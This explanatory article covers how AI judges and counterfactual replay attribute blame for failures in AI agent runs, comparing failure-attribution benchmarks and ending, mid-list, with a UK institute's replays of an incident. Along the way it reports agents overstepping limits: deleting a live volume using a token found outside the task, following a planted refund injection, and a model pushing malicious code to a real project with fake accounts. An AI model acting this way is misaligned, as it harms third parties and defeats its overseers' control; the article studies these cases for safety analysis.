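One of their stories shows how much can depend on this label. Tom tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex puts it in a blue can but tells Benni it is in the green one, which contains a different chemical. Benni uses the green can, and the flower beds that got both chemicals dry up. The recorded answer to "Did Benni cause the plant to dry out?" is no. With ordinary prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes, because the plants would have survived without Benni's act. With HCR-Reasoner, it answered no, because Benni had broken no norm and Alex's mistake came first.

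Benni did unknowingly break Tom's instruction, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the norm that matters is what Alex told him. If the model had used Tom's instruction instead, the same rules would have made Benni a cause. An agent often has instructions from its developer, its operator and its user at once, so a judge would regularly have to choose which instruction to use as the norm.

Some errors are in the rules themselves. When two simultaneous events were each enough to cause the outcome, the prompt doesn't specify whether a broken norm makes an event more or less responsible. If the model treats it as making the event more responsible, as the rest of the system does, it will contradict Icard and colleagues' finding that people call a rule-breaker *less* of a cause in that situation. The preference for earlier events is also doubtful outside chains in which each event leads to the next.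 When Alice and Zoe logged in separately, people who named only one of them usually named the later one.

### Should a judge copy people?

One argument for copying people is that changing the factor that broke a norm is often a good way to prevent a repeat. This is inferred from how organisations fix things rather than from these experiments. Companies need delete commands, but they can stop saving powerful tokens in unrelated files. A judge that names the token as the cause therefore directs attention to something they can change.

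The PocketOS case shows the limits of this argument. Immediate deletion through the API was normal for Railway's service and broke none of its rules, but Railway changed it afterwards. A judge that looked for broken rules could easily have missed it as a cause.

The other argument is that people have to understand and accept the verdict. Güver and Kneer note in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* that criminal law relies on the everyday meaning of words partly because citizens must understand the law to obey it, and because jurors without legal training help decide cases. Their later paper, *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, cites courts that apply this principle to causation. An English judge wrote in 1942 that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would, and the US Supreme Court appealed to "the common understanding of causation" in 2014. Neither paper is about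 AI judges, so extending the argument to them is another inference. An incident review also has purposes that a trial doesn't, such as finding every weakness worth fixing.

The main argument against copying people is that their verdicts may be mistaken. If dislike of a rule-breaker inflates causal ratings, a judge trained to match those ratings will learn to inflate them too. Güver and Kneer's festival experiment found such an effect for a dress code and a green cap. In another of their scenarios, Mark fires a shot at a shooting range just as a wild boar startles a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the bullet's path. In one version, the range forbids shooting without protective gloves and glasses, and Mark wears neither. In another, it forbids food and drink, and he has sneaked in potato chips. Both breaches raised his causal rating, by 0.57 to 0.81 standard deviations.

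The 680 participants also rated whether Mark could have foreseen an injury. Participants who already knew about the accident rated the injury as more foreseeable if he had broken one of these two rules, while those who answered before learning about it gave similar ratings either way. A reviewer might therefore defend a biased verdict by saying that the rule-breaker should have foreseen the harm, even though hindsight produced that belief too.

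HCR-Reasoner would probably repeat only part of this mistake. Bringing potato chips was a separate event and made no difference to the injury, so the formal tests should discard it. The glove violation is harder to discard because the rule forbids the shot itself. The shot was necessary for the injury and broke a norm, so HCR-Reasoner's last rule makes it a cause. Without the glove rule, the shot would probably not count as a cause, since the hiker had set out earlier, so the missing gloves would change the answer from no to yes.

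A judge may still have reason to consider norms. Henne and colleagues found the same tendency in predictions about colliding balls, where blame is an unlikely explanation. In the side-by-side festival experiment, the effect of the dress code and the cap disappeared, but about two-thirds of participants still rated the two men differently when the rule was a smoking ban. One could therefore aim to match what people think after comparing cases. Güver and Kneer warn that some biases survive such comparisons, so this standard isn't perfect, but it is better than copying first reactions.

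People also have habits that would improve a judge. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 causal tasks. Most models followed rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned. At PocketOS, that habit might have led a reviewer to ask about backups, which didn't appear in the trajectory.

### Three findings instead of one

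A company could avoid much of this problem by asking for three separate findings: what each factor contributed, which rules each party broke, and what should change. This is an inference from the experiments, which suggest that a single question about "the cause" mixes the three together.

Suppose a company lets an agent delete test volumes, and someone mistakenly labels a live volume as a test volume. The agent deletes it. Company policy requires a ticket number on every command, and the agent left the number out of this one. Nothing checks the number, so the command would have worked the same way with it.

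HCR-Reasoner's rules would make the deletion a cause, because it was necessary and broke a norm. If the agent had included a ticket number, they would probably have given the opposite answer, because the labelling mistake came first. Separate findings would look like this:

| Finding | The agent's command | The wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Necessary for the loss | Necessary for the loss |
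| Rule-breaking | No ticket number | Live volume marked as a test volume |
| Remedy | Delay deletions so that someone can undo them | Check whether a volume is in use before trusting its label |

The missing number stays on record, and the company may want to address it, but it doesn't affect the agent's contribution or appear among the remedies.

The judge still has to decide whether a rule was relevant, and that depends on how it assumes the agent would have obeyed. If the agent could have made up a ticket number, obeying would have changed nothing. If it had to ask a person to open a ticket, that person might have noticed the wrong label. The judge should state which of these it assumes.

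Breaking a rule can be irrelevant to a harm even if the harm would not have happened otherwise. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough*, an American case from 1899 that Güver and Kneer cite, a streetcar driver was speeding when a tree blew down onto his car. At a lawful speed he would have been somewhere else when it fell, but the court treated that as chance, because speeding doesn't make trees more likely to fall on streetcars. A judge should therefore also check whether obeying the rule usually makes this kind of harm less likely.

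Even with separate headings, a judge that has read about the missing ticket number may rate the agent's contribution higher because of it. The company could use one session to assess contribution from a record with the policies removed, and another to check compliance. The first session's record would still need to include any rule that affected what the agent did.

### When people divide evenly

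Every answer in HCR-Bench is yes or no, so a story on which people split 51 to 49 would look the same as one on which they all agree. MoCa found that such splits are common. On the full set of BIG-Bench Hard questions, the average human rater gave the recorded answer 69.6% of the time. GPT-4 with HCR-Reasoner reached 75.5%, so it predicted the recorded answer better than the average rater did, but this doesn't mean it was a better judge of causes.

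If the aim is to match people, a judge should predict the share of them who would say that the agent caused the harm. Suppose 52% of people say that an agent caused a loss. One judge gives yes a probability of 100%, and another gives it 52%. Both count as correct if the recorded answer is yes. A common score for probabilities averages the squared difference between the prediction and each person's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and the certain judge gets 0.48 while the other gets 0.25.

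But a verdict of 52% isn't much use to a company unless it also knows why people disagree. They may have read the facts differently, understood "cause" differently, or applied different norms, as readers did with the stories about abortion and euthanasia. Asking about contribution and rule-breaking separately should remove some of the disagreement, since people who argue over whether the agent caused the loss may still agree that its command was necessary. If they disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to trust a label, more analysis of the log won't help, and someone at the company has to decide what the rule is.

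## Which agent failed, and at which step: two benchmarks that disagree

In a team of AI agents, several agents with different roles take turns working on a task. When the team gets the answer wrong, engineers debugging it want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. This question is narrower than what caused a harm, and researchers call answering it failure attribution. Doing it by hand takes hours of reading logs, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI judges.

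Two benchmarks measure how well AI judges identify which agent failed and at which step, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Who&When, from 2025, found that judges did little better than guessing at finding the step. MP-Bench, from March 2026, argues that judges are fairly good at it and looked bad only because Who&When accepts a single answer.

### One agent and one step

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the logs, which average about 9 steps, and people designed the team in the other 58, which average about 29.

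Each log has a label that names one agent and one step, the decisive error. This is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one, so it is a form of the but-for test. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write it out formally. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the team carry on from there. If we call the new run τ′, step t is a decisive error when

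Z(τ) = 0 and Z(τ′) = 1

A run can have several decisive errors, in which case the label goes to the earliest:

t* = min{t : step t is a decisive error}

The words "carry on from there" matter a great deal. Suppose four agents have to work out what three train tickets cost this year.

1. The planner tells the others to use last year's price list.
2. The searcher finds that list.
3. The calculator adds up the three prices and gets the sum wrong.
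4. The writer reports the total.

Either mistake was enough to spoil the answer. The table shows what happens if we correct only one of them.

| Correction | Later steps stay as they were | Later steps go right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner picks this year's list | Wrong total, because of the sum | Right total |
| Calculator adds correctly | Wrong total, because of the list | Wrong total, because of the list |

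If later steps stay as they were, neither mistake is decisive and the run has no label. The planner's mistake becomes decisive only if we assume that the calculator would have added correctly the second time. No similar assumption can make the calculator's mistake decisive, because everything before step 3 stays fixed, including the wrong list. The definition therefore favours labelling early mistakes as decisive. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each mistake a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

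The assumption may be reasonable, since the calculator would face different numbers and might well get them right. Rerunning the team from the corrected step would show how often the calculator does. Who&When's labels instead come from people who read the logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

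The earliest-error rule adds a second preference for early steps. Suppose the calculator had added correctly, and the writer was supposed to check the year of the price list but didn't. Correcting either the planner or the writer would fix the answer, so both errors are decisive, and the planner gets the label because its error came first. That label wouldn't help an engineer find out why the check failed.

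Three experts labelled the logs. They were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels, but the benchmark needs one agent and one step for every log, so they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. People who use the benchmark see only the agreed labels, with no record of the experts' uncertainty.

### From 14% to about half

The creators of Who&When tried three ways of putting the question to a judge.

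- **Whole log:** the judge reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step is left.

A judge that goes step by step must rule on each step before reading the later ones, where another agent may repair the mistake. Binary search needs only five questions for a log of 32 steps, but a single wrong answer eliminates the correct step. A judge that picked the right half 85% of the time would find the right step in only 44% of such logs (0.85⁵).

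Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying which agent failed, with 53.5% correct, and going step by step was the best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. When Jin and colleagues later picked steps at random, they were right in 16.4% of the short logs and 5.7% of the long ones, or about 13% overall, only slightly below the best original method.

Newer models do much better on the same question. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put it directly to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of long ones, while Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long logs. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage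 points, and the order of the models means little.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It passes the judge only the 20% of steps that look least normal, together with their neighbours. Combined with an existing judging method called CORRECT, the filter raised accuracy to 72.3% for identifying the agent and 50.0% for identifying the step. The step that experts had labelled decisive was among the 20% in 91% of long logs and 98% of short ones, so such steps do tend to be unusual. But the filter measures how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure, as its creators acknowledge. If agents in some company routinely took a dangerous shortcut, the filter might discard that step before the judge saw it.

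*DeFA* (2026) appears to have the highest overall step score so far, at 52.7%. Its method traces what each step relied on and what later depended on it. Jin and colleagues' own system, ReCast, is a small network that scores each step from a language model's internal activity. The table compares these results.

| Labelled step found (%) | Short logs | Long logs | All logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.7 | about 13 |
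| Best original method, 2025 | – | – | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4 | 35.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0 | 39.3 | – |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 58.7 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7 |

Scores are far higher when researchers plant the error. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, researchers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserted a mistake, so they know which step is wrong. ReCast finds that step 91.4% of the time. It had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, which explains part of the increase. But GPT-5.6 Luna, with no such training, found the error in 63.6% of these runs when it went through them step by step, compared with 32.0% of Who&When's short logs and 19.0% of its long ones.

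The gap between the two benchmarks could come from doubtful labels in Who&When, from harder failures there, or from both. A random guess is right in 25.7% of the Pro runs, so that task is easier to begin with. A planted error is also the only one in a run that had been going well, whereas a natural failure may contain several mistakes or none that stands out.

Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that models encode the answer internally but don't output it. They trained simple probes to find the labelled step from the internal activity of small models. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of short logs, while the model itself never got above 14.3% with any of three prompts. But the probes were trained on other labelled logs from the same benchmark, so they may have learned what a labelled step in Who&When usually looks like, which the model could not have learned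 from a prompt.

### Three experts who did not have to agree

MP-Bench allows more than one answer about where a run failed. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 289 logs, 169 from a hand-designed team of agents and 120 from automatically assembled ones. They hired three engineers with at least five years of AI experience each. Each engineer read every log alone, decided for each step whether it was a mistake, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done, and the three did not have to reach a consensus.

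The main example given by In and colleagues is a team of agents that tries to solve a task by writing code. One analyst thinks the team should have searched the web first, and so places the failure at the step where an agent chose to write code. Another thinks code was a good way to start and looks for the failure elsewhere, perhaps in the code itself. The two can agree about everything that happened and still name different agents, because each compares the run with a different idea of a correct plan.

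The three experts often disagreed about which steps were mistakes. Of the steps marked as mistakes, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, according to In and colleagues, who conclude that a failure often has no single correct attribution.

The 60% is easy to misread. From the three shares above, one can work out that an average pair disagreed on about 56% of the steps that somebody had marked:

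⅔ × (27.8% + 56.1%) ≈ 56%

So the 60% is very probably a share of marked steps, not of failed runs. The two shares can be very different, because one thorough expert can mark many steps that the others don't. If one expert marks steps 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 while the other two mark only step 2, all three agree that step 2 was a mistake, yet 80% of the marked steps have a single vote.

The experts also had a different task from the one in Who&When. They had to mark each action as correct or incorrect and include every repetition of the same mistake. They did not have to say which mistake made the run fail, and some of the logs may even end in a right answer. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a mistake. They might have agreed more if asked to name a single decisive step, but MP-Bench cannot show this.

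### Scoring more than one answer

In and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read the whole log three times and listed every mistake it found. They set the temperature to 1 so that the three answers would vary. They then compared two rankings of the steps, one by how many of the three runs had listed each step and the other by how many experts had marked it.

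Their score, nDCG@5, looks at the model's top five steps and gives less credit for a good step the further down it appears:

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + g₄/log₂5 + g₅/log₂6

Here g₁ is the value of the step ranked first, g₂ is the value of the step ranked second, and so on. In the simplest version, a step's value is the number of experts who marked it. Dividing the DCG by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

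A diagram in the paper shows a log of four steps. All three experts marked step 1, two marked step 3, and one each marked steps 2 and 4. The model ranks the steps in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. It would score zero on a test with one right answer, because it ranked step 2 first and only one expert marked that step. Its nDCG is 4.32/5.19, or 0.83. Even the worst possible order would score 0.76, because every step got at least one vote.

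Accepting several answers therefore does make success easier. In a log of eight steps, a random guess is right 12.5% of the time if one step counts as correct and 37.5% of the time if three do. We can correct for this by measuring how far a judge gets from chance towards a perfect score:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With eight steps to choose from, a judge that is right half the time scores 0.43 after correction for guessing if one step is acceptable, but 0.20 if three are. *RecordRoute* (2026) would need the same correction, because it counts an answer as correct if it falls within a set of accepted agents and steps.

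In and colleagues do include a random baseline, scored the same way as the models. The table gives the version of nDCG@5 that puts extra weight on steps with more votes.

| | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Most of the models score well above chance, so their lists of mistakes resemble the experts' lists. But when steps count in direct proportion to their votes, o3-mini scores 0.41 on short logs, slightly below the random ranking's 0.42. The claim by In and colleagues that every model scored substantially higher than the random baseline is therefore not quite right.

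A random ranking is also a weak baseline. If experts mostly mark steps in the middle of a log, a program that always names the middle steps would beat it without reading the log. We also don't know how well a human would score. In and colleagues could find out by scoring each expert against the other two, which would show how close to 1 a judge could hope to get.

### Was the single answer to blame?

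In and colleagues claim that earlier judges did badly because the benchmarks assumed a single correct answer, not because the models lacked ability. Testing this would require scoring the same models on the same logs twice, once with one accepted answer and once with several. In and colleagues did not do this, and they changed the models, logs, labels and score all at once from the original Who&When experiments.

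The DuoTrace experiments come closest to a comparison, since they ran GPT-5 without the filter on both benchmarks. GPT-5 found Who&When's labelled step in 18.3% of short logs and 12.1% of long ones, where chance is about 16% and 6%. On MP-Bench it scored 0.64 and 0.36, well above a random ranking. The same model can therefore look nearly useless on Who&When and competent on MP-Bench, which gives the claim some support.

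But another possible explanation is that GPT-5 was good at recognising mistakes and poor at working out which one was decisive. MP-Bench tests only the first skill, while Who&When tests both. The second is the harder and more important part of an incident review, and a benchmark that leaves it out cannot show that judges can do it.

The recent scores are stronger evidence against the claim. Who&When still accepts one answer, and the best step accuracy has gone from 14.2% to over 50% anyway. Better models and methods must account for a good deal of that. Doubtful labels probably do limit how much further scores can rise, but the experts were sure of 70–85% of their labels, so current judges ought to have some way to go before they reach that limit. (Experts can of course be sure and still disagree with each other.)

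In and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that running a model several times brings out different perspectives on a failure, much as asking several experts does. At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, GPT-5.1 scored 0.552, the same as at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 at temperature 0 and 0.592 at temperature 1. Only the small model Qwen3-8B scored much lower at temperature 0. Mixing models worked better. The best trios, with one run per model, scored 0.50 on long logs and 0.82 on short ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.79 for the best single model run three times. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore use a different model, preferably from a different developer.

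### What a split between experts can mean

Two experts who mark different steps may disagree about the facts. One may think the searcher overlooked a ticket price on the web page, while the other thinks the price wasn't there. Better records can settle this. TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), gives the judge complete records of each run, which Zheng and colleagues say can improve accuracy substantially.

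In the web-first example, the experts instead disagree about the standard of conduct. They also disagree about the standard when one expert marks whatever turned out wrong and another marks only what the agent should have known was wrong. A searcher that relied on a convincing but false web page made a mistake only by the first standard. *CoLFA* (2026) uses the second standard in its prompt, which instructs the judge to assess each action on the information available at that step. Most prompts don't specify a standard, so two judges can disagree for the same reason two experts do.

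People can also agree on the facts and on which steps were mistakes, yet choose different mistakes to blame. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), annotators went back to 88 of the Who&When runs and marked the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest departure from the right course that led to it. The origin can come before the decisive error, and when it does, the paper treats the two steps as answers to different questions. The judge's prompt in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses another rule, which excludes mistakes the team later corrected and breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocked recovery.

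These rules can point to different agents in the same run. In the version of the train-ticket example where the writer should have checked the year, the failure started with the planner. But the team could still have recovered until the writer sent the total, so looking for the point of no return leads to the writer. Both are valid readings of the log, and an engineer needs the first to improve the plans and the second to improve the checks.

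MP-Bench's experts did not have to select a single failed step, so their disagreements must come mainly from facts, standards and thoroughness. Their written reasons could show which of these was the source. For instance, if two experts propose different ideal actions for the same step, they probably disagree about the standard. MP-Bench used GPT-5.1 to merge the reasons for each step into a single explanation, which makes scoring easier but hides this information. A company that asks several judges or reviewers about an incident should keep their reasons separate.

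### From wrong answers to harms

Both benchmarks use questions with a correct answer. An agent that harms someone may well have completed its task, so a company that looks for causes only in failed runs would miss that agent. One could redefine Z so that 0 means the harm happened and 1 means it didn't. The formula would still work, but it would pick out very different steps.

An agent can usually prevent a harm just by stopping, whereas fixing a wrong answer requires some agent to do something right. If stopping counts as a correct action, then every step before the PocketOS deletion was a decisive error, and the earliest-error rule selects the first thing the agent did that day. A reviewer can avoid this absurd result only by first deciding which steps were mistakes, and that requires a norm. If the norm is that the agent should not look for credentials outside its task, then the search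 for a token is the decisive error. The delete command, which most people would probably name, is not, because it came later.

The benchmarks also limit what can be blamed. Jin and colleagues treat only the models' actions as candidates, so a judge could never blame the token's permissions or the missing delay in Railway's API. *ASCon* (2026) instructs a judge that finds no obvious mistake to "select the single most likely responsible agent". This is harmless in a benchmark where every log has a culprit, but in an incident review the judge would blame an agent even if the real problem was a bad default setting.

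*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a wider set of categories for failures, including the agent, its authority, its environment, the evaluator and governance. Reviewers can name a primary cause and contributing ones, and a case can remain contested, for example when two computer systems have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place. PocketOS would fit this scheme, with the guess under "agent" and the token with too much access under "authority". But nobody has shown that AI judges can apply such categories as accurately as they can name a step.

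The lesson that carries over best from these benchmarks is that it is hard to find one event in a long record. The step scores matter more here than the agent scores, because a single agent did everything at PocketOS and a judge asked only to name the agent would always have been right. On logs of around 30 steps, the best judges still miss the labelled step more often than they find it. A judge would probably do better at finding the last act before a harm, since a delete command is easier to spot than a subtle error in a search. But the earlier decision that made the harm likely, such as looking for a token instead of asking a person, is much more like the mistakes in Who&When.

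## Rerunning the trajectory: Causal Agent Replay and the UK institute's test

An AI judge that reads a log has to infer what would have happened if a step had gone differently. When the agent can still run, engineers can change one step or fact, rerun the agent from that point, and see what changes, a method called counterfactual replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for this method, released in June.

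Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah considers it a mistake to blame the step that issues the refund, though it is the obvious candidate, because it only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

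### Redrawing one step

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently on a second try. Shah uses this to measure how much each step mattered. The method treats the run as a causal model, in which each action depends on everything the agent had seen by then:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the result its tool returned, and y is a score for the outcome, which the user defines. The agent chooses aₖ from a state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. To test step k, the software does the following:

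1. It restores the state sₖ exactly, with all earlier steps as they were.
2. It has the same model choose action k again, which Shah calls resampling.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, making every later choice afresh.
4. It repeats this many times and counts how many runs end badly.
5. It compares that rate with the original run and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another model from that step on.

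The third part of the procedure causes a problem. Suppose that when the support agent makes its decision again, it chooses the refund 60% of the time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Issue the refund | 98% | −2 points |
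| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Rerunning from the look-up also reruns the decision, so the look-up seems to matter as much as the decision even if the agent looks up the order the same way every time. All of the look-up's apparent effect then comes from the decision. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step whose confidence interval excludes zero, since the size of the effect can't identify the responsible step. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last step at which another try could still have rescued the run.

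With a modest number of reruns, the rule correctly picks the decision, but more reruns can change the answer. If a user redraws the "issue the refund" step 20 times, all 20 runs will probably end in a refund. With 2,000 reruns, about 40 won't, so the confidence interval will exclude zero and the rule will pick this step, which Shah says we shouldn't blame. Requiring a minimum effect of, say, 10 points would prevent this, but the rule as Shah states it has no minimum.

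The rule also tends to select a later step than Who&When's earliest-error rule does. In the train-ticket example where the writer should have checked the year of the price list, Shah's rule would select the writer instead of the planner, provided the writer sometimes makes the check when its step is rerun.

A more serious limitation is that resampling only reveals mistakes the agent might not have repeated. If the support agent fell for the planted instruction every time, redrawing its decision would change nothing, and no step would qualify as the point of commitment. The test therefore misses the mistakes an agent makes most consistently, which are probably the ones a company most needs to fix. Forcing a different action would expose them, but someone would have to choose that action.

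### Dividing the credit between two steps

Testing one step at a time can also mislead when two steps interact. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at two steps, and either mistake is usually enough to make the run fail. Changing either step alone cuts the failure rate by 10 points, but changing both cuts it by 80. The separate results add up to only 20 points, which leaves 60 unexplained.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, deals with this by changing the steps one after another, measuring how much each change adds, and averaging that amount over every possible order.

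| Order of changes | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 10 | 70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

Each step gets credit for 40 points, and the credits always add up to the full effect.

Shah's own test case has the opposite structure, because the failure occurs only if both steps go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If both steps went wrong in the original run, redrawing only one lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, and redrawing both lowers it to 9%. Whichever step is redrawn first accounts for 70 points of the drop and the other for 21, so each step gets 45.5 points when averaged over both orders.

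| Cut in the failure rate | Either mistake usually enough | Both mistakes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one step alone | 10 | 70 |
| Changing both | 80 | 91 |
| Shapley credit for each step | 40 | 45.5 |

The credits are nearly the same, but an engineer should respond very differently to the two cases. Fixing either step alone hardly helps in the first case but prevents most of the failures in the second. Someone who saw only the Shapley credits couldn't tell the cases apart, so it makes sense to report the single-step results alongside the credits. Chockler and Halpern's measure separates the two cases if we treat the probabilities as certainties, giving each mistake a degree of 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second, but its numbers aren't shares as the Shapley credits are.

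The calculation grows quickly with the number of steps. A run of 10 steps has about 3.6 million possible orders, so Shah's software takes a random sample of orders and pairs each with its reverse. Even 50 orders, with 20 reruns for each measurement, would require about 10,000 reruns. Small effects also take many reruns to distinguish from random variation. An engineer needs about 200 reruns of each version to have a good chance of telling a failure rate of 90% from one of 80%.

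Some combinations may also make little sense. To redraw step 1 while keeping step 2, the software has to insert the original second action into a run where the first action may be different. If the PocketOS agent had asked a person for help instead of searching for a token, it would have had no token for its original delete command.

### A test with planted causes

Shah checked the software on small artificial models with known right answers. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome. The software identified that step and found no significant effect from redrawing the last one. In the model where two steps both had to go wrong, it gave them credits of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455, and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

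The one-step-at-a-time method overcounted in that model, as Shah expected. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so by the arithmetic above the first step gets 91 points and the second gets 70. The total is 161 points, when there are only 91 to explain. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step, although both steps were equally necessary for the failure.

These tests show that the software calculates what it is supposed to, which is worth checking because a faulty attribution tool can produce plausible reports. But they provide little evidence of how well it finds causes in real agents. The artificial models have a handful of steps with fixed probabilities, while a real agent's choice at step 40 may depend on the wording of something it read at step 3. The refund demonstration uses fake tools and has no independent evidence of which step was responsible. Shah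 also gives no score for the method on Who&When's logs, so we can't compare it with the AI judges.

### Working out the counterfactual from the log

Reviewers often have only a log. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (February 2026) describes a system called CHIEF, which tries to get closer to a causal answer by having a language model reconstruct which steps depended on which. In one of the paper's logs, the agent in charge notes at step 14 that a place must be within a five-minute walk. The web-browsing agent ignores this limit at step 16, and the failure becomes visible at step 19. CHIEF tries to trace the visible failure to its source.

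CHIEF first divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. It links two steps when one used the other's output. It then describes what success would have looked like for each subtask, including the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the evidence the agents should have checked.

CHIEF compares these descriptions with what happened, narrowing its search from subtasks to agents to single steps. When it finds a suspicious step, it checks the step's inputs. If the inputs were sound but the output was wrong, the error started at that step. If the inputs were already wrong, CHIEF follows the links back to where the information first became corrupted. It treats loops separately, holding an agent responsible if it keeps giving the same orders despite repeated errors. If the agent tries new approaches and they keep failing, CHIEF instead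 holds the agent carrying them out responsible.

On Who&When, CHIEF identified the labelled agent in about 77% of both short and long logs. It identified the labelled step in 52.0% of the short logs but only 29.3% of the long ones. Tracing dependencies therefore seems to help more with finding which agent made the mistake than with finding where a long run went wrong. Even a perfect score would show only that CHIEF's judgments about what would have happened otherwise match those of the experts who labelled the logs. We would still need a rerun to know whether the task would have succeeded with the step corrected.

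CHIEF's standard of success comes partly from worked solutions to tasks in two existing benchmarks. Nobody has worked solutions for incidents like PocketOS, so a model reviewing such an incident would have to supply its own standard for what the agent should have done.

As Shah describes it, AgenTracer, a system from 2025, replaces an action in a failed run with a correct one and replays the rest. It then uses the results to train a model that can score the steps in new logs without rerunning anything. Because the training labels are based on what happened in a rerun, they are better evidence of causation than a reader's opinion.

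Replacing a decision also measures something different from resampling it. Suppose the support agent chooses the refund 95% of the time. Resampling the decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 5 points, but replacing it with a refusal lowers the rate by up to 100 points. The first number measures how much luck was involved, and the second measures how much the decision mattered. The second seems more useful for most incident reviews, as long as people agree on what the correct action was.

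*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* describes trained models like AgenTracer's as highly accurate, which suggests that decisive errors leave patterns in the text that a fairly small model can learn. It also warns that these models may do worse on logs from agents they haven't seen. This matters especially for incident review, because a company that has just had a new kind of accident has no similar accidents to train on.

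### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used counterfactual replay to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing how well models could hack, using challenges in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute did 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

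In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests it may have attacked because it thought they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute by changing what the model had been told and running it again (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

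Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In every version they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits, which added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider or removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. Among other things, the edited summary said that:

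- the agent was on the live public internet
- the project's only connection to the exercise was a coincidence of names
- the maintainer was outside the authorised targets
- real people would suffer the consequences

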